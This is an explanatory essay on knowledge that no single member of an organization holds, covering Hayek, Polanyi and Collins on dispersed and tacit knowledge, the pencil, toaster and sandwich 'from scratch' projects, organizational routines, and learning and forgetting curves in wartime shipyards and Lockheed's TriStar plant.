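# Distributed and Tacit Knowledge That No Single Member of an Organization Possesses

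## Dispersed knowledge and tacit knowledge

Much of what an organization can do rests on knowledge that none of its members has in full. To bring a large naval vessel into port, for example, sailors on deck take bearings on landmarks, someone else records them, and another person plots them as lines on a chart. The ship is roughly where the lines cross. By then it has moved, so the team repeats the process, and the officer who gives the steering orders relies on a chart that other people made. Nobody on the bridge could do all this alone. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes going to sea on a series of ships to study this work in *Navigating US Navy Ships*. According to *The technology of team navigation*, AcaWiki's summary of one of his papers, he argues that the way knowledge overlaps among the team makes the whole "very robust in the face of individual component failure".

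Knowledge can be out of any one member's reach because it is dispersed or because it is tacit. Dispersed knowledge is split among many people, so that no one has all of it, whether or not anyone could write each part down. Tacit knowledge is what people show in what they do but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Its opposite, explicit knowledge, exists in words, symbols or drawings, which anyone can store and copy without the owner. Work on a ship's bridge uses both tacit and explicit knowledge. A bearing is explicit, since it is a number that one sailor calls out to another. Finding the right church tower quickly from a moving deck takes practice, and a sailor who does it well may have little to say about how.

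### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of dispersed knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central economic planning. He wrote that the relevant facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", each held by a different person. If one person knew everyone's preferences, all the available means and every other relevant fact, the problem of how to use those means would be "purely one of logic". Nobody is ever in that position, so Hayek argued that economists had set themselves the wrong problem.

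Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, though someone would still have to choose the experts. His argument rests instead on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine stands idle part of the time, that someone's skill is going to waste, or that there is surplus stock to draw on while deliveries are interrupted. A shipper earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent may know almost nothing except which opportunities are open this week. Such knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively helps whoever does.

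Hayek gave two reasons against sending all dispersed knowledge to a central office. First, a central office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. Second, conditions change. Goods keep flowing, he wrote, because people make new arrangements every day in light of facts they did not know the day before, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". He concluded that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot", who also needs some information about conditions elsewhere, which Hayek expected prices to provide.

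He was writing about whole economies, but some of his evidence comes from inside firms. He pointed out that managers with the same technical facilities produce at very different costs, and that keeping costs down takes up much of a manager's energy. Later writers have applied the argument to organizations themselves. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives an example from software. A developer knows that a caching layer, which stores data temporarily, keeps a user's data for 72 hours after deletion. Managers and specialists in the field know who the users are and how vulnerable they might be. Judging whether the delay matters requires both pieces of knowledge, which usually no single person has.

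Knowledge can be thoroughly dispersed even if none of it is hard to put into words. Gogoll describes much of developers' knowledge as tacit, which may be true in general, but the developer could state the 72 hours in a one-line e-mail. The manager doesn't learn of it because the developer thinks of it as a technical setting, and a manager who has never heard of the cache has no reason to ask. Most of Hayek's examples are also easy to state. The shipper, for instance, could tell someone that the hold is half empty.

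### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from what a single person can do. His short 1966 book, *The Tacit Dimension*, begins from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example, which the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that we can recognize a face we know among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already shown how hard it is to describe a face. The British police had witnesses build a likeness of a suspect from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognized him only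 after seeing a film of him walking.

The best-known example comes from the earlier and longer *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Cyclists stay upright by steering into a series of curves, and Polanyi worked out the rule they follow. If the bicycle is off balance by an angle α and moving at speed v, the radius r of the curve has to satisfy

r ∝ v² / α

so that at twice the speed, for the same imbalance, the curve needs four times the radius. Cyclists keep to this rule without knowing it. Learning it would hardly help them either, as Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, explains, partly because the rule leaves out a host of other particulars that riders also deal with and also cannot name.

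Polanyi used attention to explain why skilled people struggle to describe what they do. Someone driving in a nail watches the nail. They also feel the hammer in their palm, but they use that feeling to attend to the nail. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail focal and the awareness of the palm subsidiary, and he held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers loses her focus on the music. An expert may therefore explain a skill poorly without hiding anything, because the parts of the skill work only while the expert is attending to something else.

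Polanyi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to industry as well as to bicycles and pianos, in passages that Beira (2026) collects in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi writes that even in making cloth or steel, where engineers have put a great deal into words, the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product depend on "a measure of unspecifiable know-how".

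Polanyi conceded that motion studies, which break a worker's movements into their elements, can identify parts of a skill and help in training. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of combining them. Similarly, he said that instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to discover what the teacher has not managed to say.

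Tsoukas goes further, arguing that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do. He is criticizing an influential management book, Nonaka and Takeuchi's *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), which he says treats tacit knowledge as knowledge yet to be converted into explicit form. His claim seems right about a skill as a whole but too strong about its parts, since Polanyi himself wrote that switching attention to the particulars can make knowing less tacit. Elicitation means getting experts to state what they know, through interviews, observation or analysis of their decisions. How much of a given skill it can recover is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a baker and a welder.

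A more basic objection is that none of this is knowledge at all. A 1967 reviewer of *The Tacit Dimension* in the *Review of Metaphysics* called it Polanyi's "crucial, unjustified assumption" that tacit knowing is a kind of knowing, and asked why we should not treat it as patterned behavior instead. *Knowing How and Knowing That*, by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), had already separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Ryle argued that a stupid chess player can memorize every maxim a clever one has to offer and still play stupidly. He also argued that if applying a maxim intelligently always meant consulting another maxim first, no intelligent act could ever begin. On this view, a cyclist who rides well knows how to ride without needing a hidden statement of the rule in mind.

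### Why one can occur without the other

Dispersal refers to how many people share the knowledge, and tacitness to whether anyone has put it into words. Either can occur without the other.

| | Explicit | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| **One person has all of it** | A recipe in a cook's notebook | A lone craftsman's skill |
| **Many people each have a part** | A stock list spread over a firm's branches | The combined skills of a steelworks' crew |

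The firm can compile its stock list in an afternoon by having every branch send in its page, though it will have to do so again next week because, as Hayek argued, local circumstances keep changing. The craftsman's skill can't be written down and sent in this way, but one person has all of it, and an apprentice can learn most of it by working alongside the craftsman for some years.

The steelworks is the hard case because neither collecting documents nor training an apprentice is enough on its own. The crew's documents leave out whatever makes the steel good, and an apprentice who learns from one master acquires only that master's share of the skill. Some of the skill may lie in how the furnace workers and the rolling mill workers have adjusted to each other. If so, neither group could demonstrate that part without the other.

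### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He eventually concluded that "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge, with different prospects of being written down. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sets out all three.

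Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping secrets, or the person who knows may not realize what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People can make this kind explicit, a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, comes from the nature of the human body and brain. Collins holds that it too can in principle be made explicit, though this may take scientists and may not help the rider. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and includes knowing what is appropriate in a given setting. Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

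He insists that the three usually occur together. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, he argues, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is held by the people who eat bread. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, and studying muscles would not explain why.

Critics have challenged each part of this scheme. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls relational tacit knowledge an "interloper" because if I know something and don't tell you, I have explicit knowledge and you have none, so nothing about it is tacit. This is correct about secrets, which are a case of dispersal, but less convincing about mismatched saliences. A technician who has always tightened a clamp in a certain way, and never thought to mention it, may well never have put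 it into words even privately.

Thornton's objection concerns somatic tacit knowledge. Collins had suggested that bicycle riding is "not quite so tacit after all", since a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by Polanyi's formula. But a robot's success shouldn't change what a human rider knows. This distinction matters for organizations because a firm may be able to build a machine that does a job without any of its workers becoming able to say how they do it.

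Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind, and the dispute matters because this is the only kind that Collins thinks cannot be put into writing. Taber doubts this, arguing that if people can detect the cues that show what is appropriate, then someone could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a collective knows anything. If Turner is right, the baker's standard is held separately by many people who have adjusted to one another, and collective tacit knowledge looks like tacit knowledge that is also widely dispersed. Collins does not claim to have proved that codifying it is impossible, and he allows that "tomorrow some genius may come up with a scientific explanation of the social".

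### What "no single member possesses it" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes no one happens to know everything, though one person could. The branches' stock list is an example, and the navigation team is probably close to one, given how much its members' knowledge overlaps. A sailor with enough years at sea could presumably learn every station on the bridge, and would then be unable to do the whole team's work only because one person cannot physically work every station at once.

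Sometimes there is too much knowledge for any one person to learn. Hayek's circumstances of time and place are too many and change too fast for anyone to keep up with, although he allowed that a single mind with all the information was "just conceptually possible". Tacit knowledge can also exceed what one person can learn, because it can take years of practice to acquire. Polanyi remarks that a taxonomist needs many years of practice to become expert at classifying new insects, in a field with 800,000 known kinds. A person could learn any one of ten skills that each take ten years, but no one will ever have all ten. Both limits come from the length of a human life and the size of a human memory, so they would not apply to a holder of knowledge with a longer life or a larger memory.

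Sometimes a process works although no one knows what makes it work. The early builders of Collins's laser did not necessarily know that its top electrical lead had to be short. They copied designs that had short leads "without knowing why", and their lasers worked. Thornton objects that this can't be tacit knowledge, because nobody was responding to the length of the lead. He is probably right about the term, but that makes the practical difficulty worse, because even a perfect interview with every one of those builders would have revealed nothing about the lead. Hayek thought social life was full of "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand" but which help us anyway. To learn what makes such a process work, someone has to experiment on it. The alternative is to copy all of it and hope that the copy includes the part that matters.

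An organization that can do more than its members can explain raises four questions. Was the knowledge held by one person, many people, or nobody? Was it in documents, in habits that nobody had described, or in the design of the equipment? Did it reach someone else through a drawing, a visit, a newly hired worker, or a copied machine? What was lost in the transfer?

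## Making a pencil, a toaster and a sandwich from scratch

The best-known example of dispersed knowledge is an ordinary wooden pencil. *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) is written as the autobiography of a real pencil, the Eberhard Faber company's Mongol 482. Leonard Read ran the Foundation for Economic Education, an American group that promotes free markets. He claimed that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knew how to make a pencil, even though American factories made about 1.5 billion of them a year.

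Read traces each part to its origins. The wood is cedar from northern California and Oregon. A mill cuts it into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick, then dries, tints and waxes them. At the factory, one machine cuts eight grooves in each slat. Another lays leads in every other slat and glues a second slat on top, and each glued pair yields eight pencils. The lead is graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), mixed with clay from Mississippi and baked for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The pencil then gets six coats of lacquer, a brass band, and an eraser whose main ingredient is rapeseed oil reacted with sulfur chloride. Each material also depends on other trades. Someone made the loggers' saws, someone else mined the ore for them, and thousands of people helped produce the loggers' coffee.

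By Read's count, millions of people contribute to making a pencil, and none of them, not even the pencil company's president, supplies more than a tiny part of the know-how. Nobody directs the whole process. He concluded from this that governments should "leave all creative energies uninhibited". He used mail delivery as his test case, arguing that we correctly see that no individual could know how to deliver a nation's letters, but wrongly infer that only a government can do it.

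Adam Smith had made much the same list for a laborer's coarse woollen coat in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the chapter "Of the Division of Labor" (online at Econlib), he begins with the shepherd, the wool sorter, the dyer, the spinner and the weaver, and adds the sailors who fetch the dyes. He then lists the workers needed to make just the shepherd's shears, including the miner, the furnace builder, the charcoal burner, the brickmaker and the smith. An editor's note traces the passage to earlier writers, including John Locke and Bernard Mandeville. Smith was explaining why even poor people in a rich country live as well as they do. He never says that nobody knows how to make a coat, a claim that Read added later.

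Read's list of contributors does not by itself establish his political conclusion. Neither a postmaster general nor the head of a private courier firm knows how to do every job in the business, yet government post offices did deliver the mail, and Read's complaint was about what they charged. His own list includes lighthouse keepers, many of whom worked for governments. The list does show that whoever runs any part of the chain relies on know-how they lack, but not whether prices connect the parts better than a planner could.

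### Thwaites's toaster

Read didn't try to make a pencil himself, but fifty years later Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried to make an electric toaster, apparently without having heard of Read's essay. He got the idea from a Douglas Adams novel whose hero finds himself alone among technologically primitive people and discovers that he can't build a toaster and can barely make a sandwich.

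Thwaites (2011) began *The Toaster Project* by taking apart the cheapest toaster he could find, which cost £3.94 at the British chain Argos. He counted 157 parts, or 404 when he broke them down as far as the single strands of copper in the power cord. He estimated the toaster contained at least 38 materials and thought a chemist might find over a hundred. He decided to make do with five for his own toaster: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

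Thomas Thwaites set three rules for building his toaster, according to Core77's *Book Review The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*. It had to be comparable to one sold in shops, he had to start from raw materials, and he had to work on a domestic scale. He also meant to do everything himself, with the kind of tools people had before the Industrial Revolution, but he broke this last condition by taking the train to the first mine.

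Iron gave Thwaites the most trouble. The nearest mine had become a visitor attraction, and he admits in the book's steel chapter, which Perlego excerpts, that he didn't dig the ore himself. A professor of mineral processing talked him through steelmaking and sent him to the library. In his TED talk *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites (2010) calls the undergraduate metallurgy textbooks there "completely useless" to anyone without a smelting plant. So he copied a furnace from a woodcut in a sixteenth-century treatise, using a dustbin as the furnace and a leaf blower as the bellows. After a day and about half a night, he had a lump that shattered when he hammered it. He then found a patent for industrial microwave furnaces and switched to kitchen microwaves, destroying three of them. Usborne, in *How to make a toaster*, describes the first good piece of iron as the size of a ten-pence coin. Thwaites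 never managed to make steel for a spring, so his toaster couldn't pop up.

Copper went better. He brought home water from an old mine on the island of Anglesey and ran an electric current through it to extract the dissolved metal. He cut mica from a Scottish hillside with a penknife. For plastic, he asked the oil company BP to fly him to a rig for a jug of crude, but nobody called him back. The plastic he made from potato starch cracked, and he ended up melting down plastic from a rubbish dump. He had two weeks left when he got to nickel, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*, and he bought eleven Canadian coins of almost pure nickel on eBay and made them into wire.

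The project took Thwaites nine months and 1,900 miles of travel. It cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price, not counting his labor. When he plugged the toaster into the mains at a design institute in Rotterdam, the heating element melted. He says in his talk that the toaster ran for about five seconds, though he had earlier told Usborne half a second. The bread got warm. He called this a partial success, but an economist argued in Econlib (2013) that it was a mistake to say he had succeeded at all.

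### George's sandwich

Andy George, who hosts a YouTube series from Minnesota, made a chicken sandwich from scratch, the one thing that Adams's hero could make. He grew wheat and vegetables, milked a cow for butter and cheese, killed a chicken and boiled down sea water for salt. The sandwich took six months and cost $1,500. Marketplace's *How to build a sandwich from the ground up* (2015) breaks that total into about $500 in expenses and nearly 200 hours of his labor at the minimum wage. At the US federal minimum of $7.25, though, 200 hours comes to $1,450, which would make the total about $1,950. George's site, How to Make Everything, also gives $1,500, so either he counted fewer hours or he paid himself less.

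Only the ingredients had to be from scratch, he told Strauss in *This From-Scratch Sandwich Has Just One Minor Problem*, so he used ordinary ovens and flew to Los Angeles for the sea water. He did have to build a press to get oil out of seeds, which he made from a car jack because a proper one cost a couple of thousand dollars. The mayonnaise tasted odd and the cheese was rubbery, but the sandwich was edible.

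### Missing knowledge and missing equipment

Much of what went wrong in both projects had little to do with knowledge, so neither proves that one person can't know enough to make everyday things. George needed six months because, as he told Vice, wheat takes that long to grow, and an expert farmer would have had to wait just as long. He had trouble with salt because Minnesota is far from the sea. Only the mayonnaise and the cheese look like failures of skill.

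Thwaites knew how to make plastic but lacked the equipment. Metropolis reports that making polypropylene takes a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, while most pressure cookers reach 15. He knew the figure, but to reach it at home he would have had to block the safety valve and risk an explosion. He did manage to get copper, for which the chemistry was in books and the equipment was cheap.

Iron is harder to classify. Thwaites had a correct account of the process from a professor and a working design from the treatise, but he told Science Friday's *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011) that he lacked the skill for a job that is "more art than science". This sounds like tacit knowledge, but the dustbin he used as a furnace may also have been to blame. Nobody tested this by giving an experienced smelter the same dustbin or Thwaites a proper furnace. He told Machine Design's *A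 toast to reverse engineering* that when using microwaves, he tried different times, crucibles and charcoal mixtures until he had workable iron. This suggests that one person could pick up enough of the missing skill in a few months, at least for coin-sized pieces.

The textbooks were written for readers who had a smelting plant, which Thwaites did not. Throughout the project, he noticed that the smaller the scale he worked on, the further back in time he had to go for help. Explicit knowledge can therefore be complete and still be useless to someone with the wrong equipment. Anyone who wants to make a little iron at home needs different knowledge from what steelmakers use, and most steelmakers have no reason to learn it.

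The melted element probably had a more ordinary cause. At a fixed voltage V, a wire with resistance R gives off heat at a rate of

P = V² / R

so half the resistance means twice the heat. Manufacturers use nickel-chromium wire because it has a high resistance and a high melting point, as Thwaites explains. He gave up chromium because extracting it produces a toxic by-product, and he used nickel from the coins instead. Nickel conducts far better than the alloy, so his wire may simply have drawn too much current. If that is what happened, anyone with the formula and a meter could have warned him. The knowledge was explicit and easy to find, and he would only have had to realize that he needed it.

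Most of the gap between £3.94 and £1,187.54 comes from scale. In *The Toaster Project*, an interview that shares the book's title, Britt asked Thwaites how he would bring the cost down, and Thwaites suggested making 10,000 at once. Similarly, ten people in Smith's pin factory made more than 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained person working alone might not make twenty. Smith credited practice at one task, the time saved by not switching between tasks, and machinery. The work had about eighteen steps, and any one of the ten could presumably have learned them all, so people can gain a lot from dividing up work even when it isn't too much for one person to know.

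A friend of Thwaites wrote a story that separates knowledge from labor more cleanly than the toaster project did. The story is about how long it would take to make a smartphone if you had all the knowledge and skill, so that the only limit was how fast you could move. In a reply to readers on the project's web page, *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2010) doubts that anyone could do it in a lifetime, "even with perfect knowledge". If he's right, failing to make something alone is weak evidence that one person couldn't know how to make it.

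### Hidalgo's personbyte

In *Why Information Grows* (2015), the physicist César Hidalgo uses "personbyte" to mean the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold. A product that requires N personbytes takes at least N people, and they have to be connected to each other. Connecting them takes at least N − 1 links, since each new person has to be in touch with someone already in the group. If everyone has to deal directly with everyone else, it takes N(N − 1)/2 links.

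A product that needs 100 personbytes takes at least 100 people, with between 99 and 4,950 links among them. But 100 people are enough only if no two of them know the same thing, and people who know nothing of each other's work can't easily cooperate. If everyone uses a tenth of their capacity to understand what their colleagues need, each contributes only 0.9 personbytes, and the product takes 112 people (100/0.9, rounded up). Hidalgo thinks the knowledge a firm can hold is also limited, because it gets harder to hold people together as their number grows. Products that need more knowledge than one firm can hold then require networks of firms, such as the pencil's supply chain.

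The number of personbytes needed to make a pencil could be far smaller than Read's millions of contributors, because the number of contributors mostly reflects how much work there is to do. A thousand loggers with the same skills add a thousand people to the chain but hardly more knowledge than one logger.

The personbyte is more a way of thinking about the problem than a measurement, since nobody can say how many personbytes a toaster takes. The limit also applies only to knowledge and skills that a person has to retain. Thwaites didn't need to memorize the treatise, because he could look at it again, and he could forget most of what he knew about copper by the time he was melting plastic. Someone who makes a thing alone, one part after another, may run out of time to learn before reaching the limit of what they can remember.

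### Whether anyone knows how to make a pencil

Whether anyone knows how to make a pencil depends on how many of the earlier steps count. If they include making the saws, the ships, the steel for both and the coffee, then Read is right, and no one could learn it all. But by that standard, nobody knows how to make a sandwich either. Thwaites went further, telling Britt that even if he had walked to the mines and used only pre-industrial methods, he would still have been relying on Wikipedia and textbooks.

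If the recipe starts from materials a person can buy, such as graphite, clay, cedar and lacquer, Read's claim is doubtful. He gives much of the recipe himself in a short essay, including the temperature of the oven. He says it "would take pages" to explain why the middle of the brass band has no black nickel, but one person could read that much. The method for making the core is also public. A talk on the history of the pencil, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, describes filling a mold with a paste and firing it in a kiln, and says that pencil makers still work this way. At least one person has known how to make a pencil, since Gray made some by hand for a 2004 magazine column and shows every stage, from graphite to finished pencils, in *Hand-made pencils*.

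He probably didn't know how to make millions of Mongol 482 pencils with their exact finish and at their price. That takes a factory, and the collective knowledge of a factory's staff is distinct from that of everyone in the supply chain.

Read's claim therefore mixes two of the possible meanings of "no single member possesses it". Most people have never learned the final recipe, though any of them could. The whole chain of tools needed to make other tools is too much for anyone to learn in a lifetime. Read gives no example of a process that works although nobody knows why. His chemists and loggers seem to understand their own jobs well enough, but not everyone else's.

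No single organization knows how to make a pencil from scratch either. Eberhard Faber bought its graphite from Ceylon, and nobody in the company had to know how to mine it. Unlike the sailors on a ship's bridge, who can cover for each other, a graphite miner and a cedar logger share almost no knowledge and may not know the other exists. Trade connects them and provides a different kind of protection. If the mine closes, the pencil company doesn't have to learn mining, as long as it can find another seller.

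## Routines as a store of skill in shipyards and aircraft plants

People who work in the same factory depend on each other much more closely than the miner and the logger who contribute to a pencil. A welder in a shipyard has to know how the fitters usually leave the plates, when the crane will be free and whom to ask if two edges don't meet. The fitters have to know similar things about the welder. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that organizations keep this sort of knowledge in routines, which are patterns of action that several people repeatedly carry out together.

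### Routines as memory and as truce

Nelson and Winter compared an organization's routines to a person's skills. A firm can run a routine that none of its members could describe from end to end, just as cyclists can't state the rule that keeps them upright. Each member knows how to do certain tasks and how to recognize the signal for each, which may be an order form, a phone call or a half-finished part coming down the line. Finishing one task signals someone else to start another. The routine works as long as everyone is in place and the equipment is familiar.

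Manuals and files preserve only part of a firm's skill. According to AcaWiki's summary of *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, firms mainly "remember by doing". A firm that stops making something for two years may still own the drawings and the machines, but some of the people will have left and others will be out of practice. Countries that no longer build nuclear warheads have the same worry.

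A routine also settles how hard people work, who gives orders to whom and which department gets its way. People disagree about these things, so Nelson and Winter described a working routine as a truce. Nobody writes down all its terms. A manager who changes one step to save ten minutes may reopen an old dispute over pay or status, so people often leave a routine alone even when they can see a better way. Becker and colleagues (2005) write that routines rest on "explicit or implicit agreements among the various agents involved", though they add that many routines are almost always changing. A truce affects what a firm can do with its knowledge, though it isn't knowledge itself. For example, the same written method may work in one plant and fail in another where the staff never agreed to it.

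Nelson and Winter thought that copying a routine would be costly and imperfect even for the firm that already has it, whose staff can inspect the original and have no reason to hide anything from each other. Instructions leave out whatever people have not put into words. Experienced workers can take more of the routine to a new site, but their departure weakens the old site, and they have to adjust to new colleagues and machines. Chip makers face the same difficulty when they open a second factory. Copying is even harder for a competitor, because it can't inspect the original plant or question the staff.

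The aircraft maker Lockheed twice moved production of its P-3 naval patrol plane. The economist Lanier Benkard reports in *Learning and Forgetting* that the move in the middle of a production run was disastrous for the program, while the move between two runs did little harm. This would make sense if most of the workers had left between the runs anyway, so there was less of a routine to disrupt.

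### A card game for two

Factory routines are hard to study because they involve so many people and steps. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) avoided this problem in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* by having pairs of people develop small routines while playing a card game in a laboratory.

The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of both hearts and clubs. One card lies in a target position, each of the two players holds one, and the other three are on the table. The players have to get the two of hearts into the target position. They take turns swapping cards, but one player may replace the target card only with a card of the same color, and the other only with a card of the same number.

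Suppose the target card is the four of clubs. The player who has to keep the color can't make it red, and the player who has to keep the number can't make it a two, so neither can win alone, but together they can win in two ways. The color player can put down the two of clubs, which the number player then replaces with the two of hearts. Or the number player can put down the four of hearts, which the color player then replaces with the two of hearts. Egidi repeated the experiment with many pairs in *Routines, hierarchies of problems, procedural behaviour* and stresses that each player has to discover their own sub-goal and fit it to what the partner is doing.

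The pairs of players Cohen and Bacdayan studied developed interlocking patterns of play with the main features of routines in organizations. They concluded that each player stored their own part in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is "relatively automatic and inarticulate". If so, each player held only half of the pair's routine and would have struggled to describe it. Their evidence for procedural memory is indirect, since it comes from how people played.

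Such habits can also outlast their usefulness. Cohen and Bacdayan warn that repeated sequences of action can occasionally lead to "serious suboptimality". In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo studied this with a version of the game in which players couldn't talk. Some deals are easier to win in the first of the two ways above and some in the second. They trained two groups on different deals and found that this affected how people played later, with many keeping to the method they had learned when the other would have been quicker. These players had no bosses or pay disputes, so habit can apparently keep an outdated routine going even when there is no truce to protect.

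The game shows on a small scale that part of a skill can lie in how people have adjusted to each other, which the steelworks example left open. But this skill is divided between two people only because the rules of the game require it, and anyone could learn both roles in an afternoon.

### Radios and knowing who knows what

Members of a group also learn what the others know. Psychologists call this transactive memory, an idea Daniel Wegner first developed to explain how couples remember things. One partner might remember birthdays and the other when the car needs servicing, and each knows which questions to leave to the other.

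Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested whether groups perform better when their members have trained together. They taught volunteers to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, the volunteers recalled the procedure and built a radio in groups of three. Those who had trained in a group stayed with that group, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

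Everyone had learned to build the radio, so the researchers studied videotapes of the groups at work to explain the difference between them. They examined whether members specialized in remembering different parts of the job, how smoothly they worked together and how much they trusted each other's knowledge. They concluded that group training helped mainly by building transactive memory.

The experiment leaves some doubt because people who train together also get to know and perhaps like each other, and they may learn more from watching two others make mistakes. The videotapes help rule out these explanations, but less cleanly than random assignment to separate kinds of training would. Even so, Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later research in laboratories and workplaces has consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance.

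### Liberty ships

Shipyards and aircraft plants make it possible to put numbers on learning, because they build large, similar objects and count the hours that go into each. In 1936, T. P. Wright noticed that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell as a plant made more of them. The usual formula for this learning curve is

L = A × K^(−c)

where L is the hours of labor for one unit, A is a constant, K is experience and c shows how fast people learn. In the simplest version, K is just the number of units the plant has built so far. Each doubling of K then cuts the hours by a fraction 1 − 2^(−c). Engineers came to expect a cut of 20 percent, which corresponds to c = 0.32.

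The simplest version treats a ship from three years ago as being worth as much experience as one from last month. To allow for forgetting, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) instead used a stock of knowledge that shrinks unless new production tops it up:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the month's output and λ is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nobody forgets anything and the formula becomes the ordinary learning curve.

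American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, which were standardized cargo ships, during the Second World War, and many of the workers had never built a ship before. For these yards, the estimate of λ, the fraction of the stock of knowledge retained from one month to the next, was about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would have only about 3 percent of its stock of knowledge left (0.75^12 ≈ 0.03).

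An estimate this low has the odd implication that even a yard that never stops would get almost as good as it ever will within its first year, unless it sped up. If output is steady at q ships a month, the yard's stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − λ), where forgetting cancels out new experience. With λ at 0.75, this is only four months' output.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much smaller rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". The records let him control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more hours for a while, and someone who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the extra hours for forgetting. In earlier work on the same yards, Thompson had also pointed out that new capital accounted for part of what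 looked like learning, so some of the improvement was in the equipment and would remain when workers quit.

Thompson had better data on the same yards, so the 3 percent figure is probably far too low. The wartime yards may also have been a poor place to look for forgetting. Benkard notes that when output of military aircraft is smooth, the same data may fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent rate with some. The two are much easier to tell apart in a plant whose output has collapsed and then recovered.

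### The Lockheed TriStar

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a volatile market and in fierce competition with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Output ranged from 4 planes a year to 42. Benkard obtained Lockheed's figures for the labor hours spent on each plane, excluding major parts such as the wings, which subcontractors supplied.

For the first 112 planes, hours per plane followed an ordinary learning curve, falling by about 30 percent for each doubling of output. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a second peak with plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980, even though the plant had far more total experience by then than at plane 112.

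Benkard considered several other explanations for the rise in hours per plane. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked after output had recovered. A strike in late 1977 came when the plant was making few planes anyway. The extra work of switching between models can't explain why hours on the L-1011-500, a new model with a shorter fuselage, kept rising for about two years after its introduction.

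Accounting for forgetting removed more than three quarters of the ordinary learning curve's error. In Benkard's preferred estimate, 96 percent of the stock of experience survived each month, or 61 percent over a year.

| | Product | λ per month | Left after a year | Stock levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | about 0.75 | about 3% | 4 months' output |
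| Thompson | Liberty ships | close to 1, possibly 1 | most or all | much higher, if at all |
| Benkard | TriStar | 0.96 | 61% | 25 months' output |

The new model did play a part. Benkard estimates that only about 70 percent of the experience of building one model carried over to the other, even though the same plants made both, so the first L-1011-500 took about 25 percent more labor than one of the older models would have. When he ignored this incomplete carryover, λ was 0.952, and the share of experience surviving a year fell to about 55 percent. A small change of product can thus be mistaken for forgetting, a problem Thompson was able to control for in the shipyards.

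Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built the same mix of planes at a steady 20 a year, it would have needed slightly more hours of labor per plane than it actually did. Building a single model at 40 a year would have taken about 15 percent fewer hours per plane, because workers would have repeated each task before they had time to lose their skill at it.

Some economists doubt that aircraft plants lose much production knowledge. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes at Lockheed and at the plant that made the MD-80 airliner. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers run the production line during a strike, so if they know the work, the company can keep its knowledge while the strikers are out of practice.

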